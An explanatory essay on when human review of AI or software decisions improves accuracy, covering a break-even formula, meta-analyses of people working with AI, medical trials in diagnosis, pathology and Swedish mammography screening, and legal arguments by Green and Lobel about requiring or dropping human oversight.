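If a human reviewer corrects 30 per cent of wrong answers and spoils 2 per cent of right ones, her review improves accuracy only when the system is right less than about 94 per cent of the time. It raises the accuracy of a 90 per cent system to 91.2 per cent, but lowers that of a 99 per cent system to 97.3 per cent. In 1,000 decisions by the 99 per cent system, she corrects 3 of the 10 mistakes and spoils about 20 right answers. The table compares her with a reviewer who corrects 60 per cent of wrong answers and spoils 0.5 per cent of right ones.

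| Software alone | With the ordinary reviewer | With the better reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 84.4% | 91.6% |
| 90% | 91.2% | 95.6% |
| 95% | 94.6% | 97.5% |
| 99% | 97.3% | 99.1% |

The better reviewer's break-even point is 99.2 per cent. When software is very accurate, leaving its correct output alone matters far more than catching its errors. If the software is 99 per cent accurate, a one-point rise in s lowers final accuracy 99 times as much as a one-point rise in r raises it.

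### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts every mistake equally. If leaving a wrong answer in place does ten times as much harm as changing a right one to a wrong one, the break-even point for the ordinary reviewer rises from 94 to 99.3 per cent. This supports the state laws that reserve only refusals of care for clinicians, because wrongly refusing care does more harm than wrongly approving it.

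Rare disasters can also reverse the result. Suppose the 99 per cent system makes 100,000 decisions, and one of its 1,000 mistakes is a disaster as harmful as 10,000 ordinary mistakes. Without review, the total harm equals about 11,000 ordinary mistakes. With the ordinary reviewer it falls to about 9,700, even though she lowers average accuracy. This assumes that she catches the disaster as often as any other mistake, which is doubtful for something she has never seen.

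The formula also works only if whoever runs the software wants right answers. An insurer could set its program to refuse valid claims. A clinician who has to sign each refusal could then withhold the signature or tell the regulator, and accuracy figures don't measure that protection.

Some reasons for requiring a human step do not depend on accuracy, such as giving a refused borrower someone to hold responsible or someone who will listen. A lender can often do both through an appeal, which reduces accuracy less than having a person review every file. People mostly contest decisions that look wrong to them, so the software's accuracy is low in contested cases, as the success of most Medicare Advantage appeals suggests.

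### People and AI together

Experiments rarely report r and s, but many compare people alone, AI alone and the two together. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 such measurements from 420 papers on generative AI. They expressed each result as g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. People with AI outscored people alone by a g of 0.53. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would do better than about 70 per cent of people without it.

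Only 171 of the measurements came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. In those, the combination did worse by 0.35 than the person alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. Choosing the better one after seeing both scores slightly overstates its performance, because chance affects which one scores higher, but this probably explains only part of the gap.

The same researchers found a similar pattern in 2024, when they combined 106 experiments on mostly older kinds of AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that in those experiments, the combination beat both by 0.46 where people were better than the AI, but trailed the AI by 0.54 where the AI was better. We would expect this from the break-even formula, since a reviewer is more likely to spoil more answers than she fixes when the software is already better than she is.

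*Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that the losses came in decisions, while tasks such as writing showed gains. Most rules that reserve a step for a person concern decisions. The paper also reports no overall loss or gain in the experiments from 2022 and 2023. The 2026 result makes it less likely that the problem was fading, a conclusion those experiments might have suggested.

These averages are a poor guide to any single workplace, because results varied widely between experiments. The 2026 analysis also relied on AI agents for nearly all the searching, reading and data extraction, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage.

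### Doctors with a second opinion

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested GPT-4 as a collaborator, instructing it to set its own diagnosis beside the doctor's, point out disagreements and criticise both. Seventy American doctors, nearly all in internal medicine, had an hour to work through up to six written cases drawn from real patients. One group of 43 answered each case alone and then consulted the AI, while the other 27 used it from the start. Graders who did not know where an answer came from scored the diagnoses, the evidence and the proposed next steps.

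| How the answer was produced | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctor without AI | 75% |
| Doctor first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then doctor | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% (90% in the paper's abstract) |

Both groups of doctors did clearly better than doctors without AI. Neither did better than the AI alone, and the small differences could be due to chance because the AI's score came from only 30 answers. When doctors consulted the AI second, their scores on diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases and fell in 12 (8 per cent). The trial had no separate group without AI, so the researchers used the first answers of the doctors who consulted it second as the comparison. Part of that group's gain may therefore come from thinking about the case again.

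The tool's design seems to have mattered. In an earlier trial with the same cases, doctors who had an ordinary chatbot scored 76 per cent and those without it scored 74 per cent, while the model alone scored 92 per cent, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis. The doctors in the later trial also had more experience with chatbots, which may account for some of the difference in results.

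*Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a talk by the Harvard researcher Pranav Rajpurkar about a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of them on a standard measure, but its advice did not improve their performance on average because they gave it too little weight. Automation bias, or trusting software too much, leads reviewers to correct fewer of its errors, but a rule that warns only against this bias may lead them to overrule more of its correct answers.

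### When specialists give way

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people give up a right answer. In the study, 28 pathology specialists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate on the screen. One kind of DNA test needs a sample with at least 25 per cent tumour cells, so the study counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25 per cent. The AI was a real system that was highly accurate on only about half of the images.

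In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI, about 7 per cent, a specialist who had been right alone ended up wrong after seeing a wrong AI estimate. In another 29, a specialist who had been wrong moved to the right side with the AI's help. The advice therefore did slightly more harm than good on the question that decides whether the test is usable. It still brought the estimates closer to the truth on average. Without time pressure, the typical error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points.

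Estimates vary from day to day, and no group repeated the task without AI, so some of these 38 changes might have happened without the advice. But in their final estimates, specialists on average gave the AI's number nearly as much weight as their own earlier one.

The specialists had only ten seconds per image for half of the images. They gave way to wrong advice equally often with and without this limit, 19 times in 280 estimates in each case. But their wrong answers missed the true percentage by an average of 27.8 points with the limit, compared with 19.4 without it. The numbers are small, but time pressure may make a reviewer's mistakes larger without making them more frequent. More experienced specialists relied less on the AI.

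### Rare errors and lost skills

The formula treats r as fixed, but reviewers miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In 2005 the psychologists Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers search for tools among overlapping objects on a screen, a task similar to checking luggage X-rays. When half of the images contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools. When only one image in a hundred contained a tool, they missed 30 per cent.

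Better software makes errors rarer, which can make its reviewers less useful. If the ordinary reviewer's rate of catching errors fell from 30 to 15 per cent, her break-even point would drop from 94 to 88 per cent. Planted errors, like those used in airport scanners, help because they give the reviewer more errors to find as well as testing her.

Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced radiologists classified about 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right, but only about 20 per cent when it was wrong. The accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82 to 46 per cent. Training may not be enough either, since Sánchez describes a trial in which wrong advice misled physicians who had been taught about AI's weaknesses.

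Reviewers can also lose skill by working with AI every day. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In a trial with 685 patients, software that marks suspicious spots raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent. But Sánchez also reports a study of colonoscopies done without the software, in which the share fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent after clinics began to use the software routinely.

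This was a before-and-after comparison, so a change in the patients could explain part of the drop. If the effect is real, patients still benefit whenever the software is running, but patients treated while it is off do worse, and any rule that relies on the doctor to notice what the software misses becomes less effective. Code reviewers who approve more as they get used to coding agents may be changing in a similar way.

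### The Swedish mammography trial

A large trial in Sweden changed which cases got a second person, whereas the studies above added AI to a person's work or a person to the AI's. Standard practice there was a bright-line rule that two radiologists read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this practice or to AI-supported screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

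Under the new practice, software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10 (*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*). The software also gave the radiologists support in detecting cancers. The table combines the final results with detection figures from an earlier analysis of the same trial.

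| Result | Two radiologists for every scan | AI score decides |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Cancers that surfaced later, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The second row shows interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed between two screenings or within two years of the last one. The researchers aimed to show that the new practice would not increase them by more than 20 per cent. They fell by 12 per cent, with a likely range from a 35 per cent fall to an 18 per cent rise. The trial therefore met its aim, though the fall may be due to chance. Fewer of the interval cancers in the AI group were invasive (75 against 89), and fewer were larger than two centimetres or more advanced (38 against 48).

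The 80.5 per cent figure should be interpreted with care because the new practice found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, but only 0.2 fewer per 1,000 were diagnosed later. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, so most of the extra cancers found at screening would probably not have caused symptoms within two years. Finding them early may save some women's lives, but other women may have been treated for a cancer that would never have harmed them. None of the trial's analyses measured deaths or unnecessary treatment.

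The saving in work is easier to interpret. The reading workload fell by 44.3 per cent in the interim results, which covered the first 80,033 women, and by 44.2 per cent in the whole trial. Two readings each for 1,000 women make 2,000 readings, and a 44 per cent cut leaves about 1,120, so roughly 120 women in every 1,000 got a second reader.

A radiologist still read every scan, so the trial supports reserving the second reader for the riskiest scans, not removing people. It can't separate the effect of the risk score from that of the detection support. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* analyses Norwegian screening data in which fewer than half of interval cancers had received the top risk score. Under the Swedish practice, most of the women with these cancers would have had only one reader.

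In a Swedish trial called ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist with AI found about as many cancers as two radiologists, and so did AI alone, according to the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. The review advises against averaging the mammography trials because they tested different things. For instance, a Korean study in the review gave AI support to radiologists who already read scans alone, and they found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.01 without it.

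### Designs that work better

The Swedish result suggests a general method of sending people the cases where the software is weakest. Suppose software is right in 79 of the 100 cases it rates as uncertain and in 891 of the other 900, for a total of 970 out of 1,000. If an ordinary reviewer checks every case, the total falls to 960. If she checks only the 100 uncertain cases, a tenth as many, it rises to about 975.

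Nobody reviews the 900 confident cases, which still contain nine mistakes. Checking a random sample of them would show how common such mistakes are, and Utah's prescription pilots will check weekly samples in their final phase. Having people review only the uncertain cases also fails if the software is often confident and wrong. Rajpurkar proposes a similar division for X-rays, in which AI reads the cases it is confident about and clinicians read the rest, seeing its advice only when they are unsure themselves. In his study, advice helped most when the clinician was uncertain and the AI was confident, and advice the AI was unsure of did harm.

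Splitting a task into parts may help for the same reason. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI handled different sub-tasks. They warn that this doesn't prove the split caused them, since experiments that divide the work may differ in other ways.

In a study by Everett and colleagues, doctors who answered before seeing the AI's answer, an order many people recommend for reviewers, scored no higher overall than doctors who saw the AI's answer first. On diagnosis and next steps, they scored 8.9 points lower. One reason may be that the AI copied the doctors' answers, although the researchers had told it to ignore them. When the AI saw a doctor's three diagnoses first, all three appeared in its own list in 48 per cent of sampled cases, against 3 per cent when it worked first.

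In a fairer version, the person and the AI would each answer before seeing the other's answer. ScreenTrustCAD did this when it used AI as a third reader. The radiologists could not see the AI's results, and any scan above a set risk score went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this found more cancers than the usual two readings. Even where deciding first does not improve accuracy, the recorded judgment helps inspectors, which is a good reason to require it for a sample of cases but a weak reason to require it for all of them.

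Explanations have mixed effects. In the 2026 meta-analysis, experiments in which the AI explained itself showed larger gains over people alone. But Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, cite a trial in which biased advice lowered clinicians' accuracy and visual explanations did not reverse the drop. They also cite a study in which explanations made physicians agree more with a diagnosis, although many of the explanations contained errors. Explanations that make people agree with the software help when it is right and do harm when it is wrong, much as the cited passages did in the CORA study.

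Some errors can be seen only by comparing many cases. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into three layers. People in the first check single outputs as they appear, those in the second look for patterns across many cases and change the system, and those in the third enforce the law and contracts. A manager reading one file cannot tell that hiring software marks down applicants with career gaps, but an analyst comparing a thousand files could, and could then correct the software for everyone. The paper's test for oversight is whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, so by that test a signature on every file is useful only if it reduces harm in one of these ways.

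### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Legislators often permit software they would otherwise distrust because a person will review its output. Green (2022) studied government policies that prescribe human oversight and argued that people are mostly unable to do the checking these policies expect. The policies then make faulty and controversial algorithms look acceptable because a person is nominally in charge. Vendors and agencies can also avoid blame for the harm that follows.

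Green proposes a two-stage process to make agencies accountable for the system as a whole. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to review and approve the justification before the agency could start using the algorithm.

The experiments since 2022 partly support Green. Reviewers deferred to wrong advice and missed rare errors, but they also corrected many mistakes in the same studies, and the pathology specialists' estimates improved on average. The stronger part of Green's argument is the demand for evidence, because whether a particular reviewer helps depends on p, r and s, and an agency can measure all three before it launches a system. With 200 planted errors and a few thousand ordinary cases whose right answers it knows, the agency could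 estimate them well enough to tell whether the reviewer is above or below the break-even point.

Legislatures have largely kept to the older approach of relying on a person in the loop. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) finds that this is becoming the default safeguard in the White House's AI policy framework and in new state laws. Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019) described systems that seem to involve human judgment but don't. They argued that such systems mislead the people affected, who may accept a decision or decline to contest it because they believe a person made it.

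One reply to Green is that poor oversight should be improved. Gaube and colleagues agree that giving people responsibility without the power to prevent harm creates an illusion of control, but they would fix this with trained staff, time, clear duties and tools that warn of failures. Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to choose the person's role and then regulate for it, using lessons from the engineering of cockpits and control rooms. Both proposals are compatible with Green's first stage, because an agency that invests in trained overseers can also test them. His second stage is harder to apply widely. A city council could review a welfare algorithm, but nobody would expect a legislature to approve each lender's scoring model.

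### Lobel's case for requiring automation

In *Automation Rights* (2024), the law professor Orly Lobel draws a different conclusion from evidence of this kind. She finds it puzzling that lawmakers insist most on a human in the loop where the stakes are highest, even though there is significant evidence that automation works in those fields. If a machine makes fewer fatal mistakes than a person, high stakes are a reason to use the machine.

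Lobel's *The Case for Automation Rights* proposes a right to demand AI, and a duty to use it, where it consistently outperforms people. Regulators would compare AI and people on seven factors, including accuracy, cost, how easily others can trace errors, the protection of rights, and who is liable. Lobel blames the present rules on a preference for the status quo, a tendency to give possible losses more weight than possible gains, and distrust of anything artificial.

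The Swedish trial supports this argument's point about rigid rules. A statute requiring two radiologists to read every scan would have blocked a practice that found more cancers with 44 per cent less reading. But the trial is stronger evidence for permitting the new practice than for forcing every clinic to adopt it.

Accuracy in one place may not carry over to another. Sánchez describes a program that hospitals were already using to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. When independent researchers tested it, it scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Under a duty to automate, a hospital might have had to rely on the developer's more favourable figures until someone checked them. Such a duty could also speed up doctors' loss of the skills they need when software fails.

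Lobel's comparison of seven factors is a functional test. Regulators would have to weigh accuracy against rights and cost for each task, and do so again whenever the software or the human practice changed. A narrower rule would be easier to apply. A legislature could let a clinic drop a step reserved for a person after a trial in ordinary use had shown no increase in harm, and restore the step if later samples showed an increase. This rule would not include Lobel's duty to automate, but it would remove the ban that Lobel objects to.

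In August 2026, Emanuel and colleagues argued in the medical journal JAMA that AI alone may soon give better care than physicians, or than physicians directing AI, on five basic cognitive tasks. According to a summary by epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, they expect AI to do some clinical work on its own by 2030. American payment rules have no category for care without a clinician, and regulation and liability rules are still designed for care that a person supervises. A legislature that dropped the required human step would also have to decide who pays for care by AI alone, and whom a patient could sue when the software is wrong.
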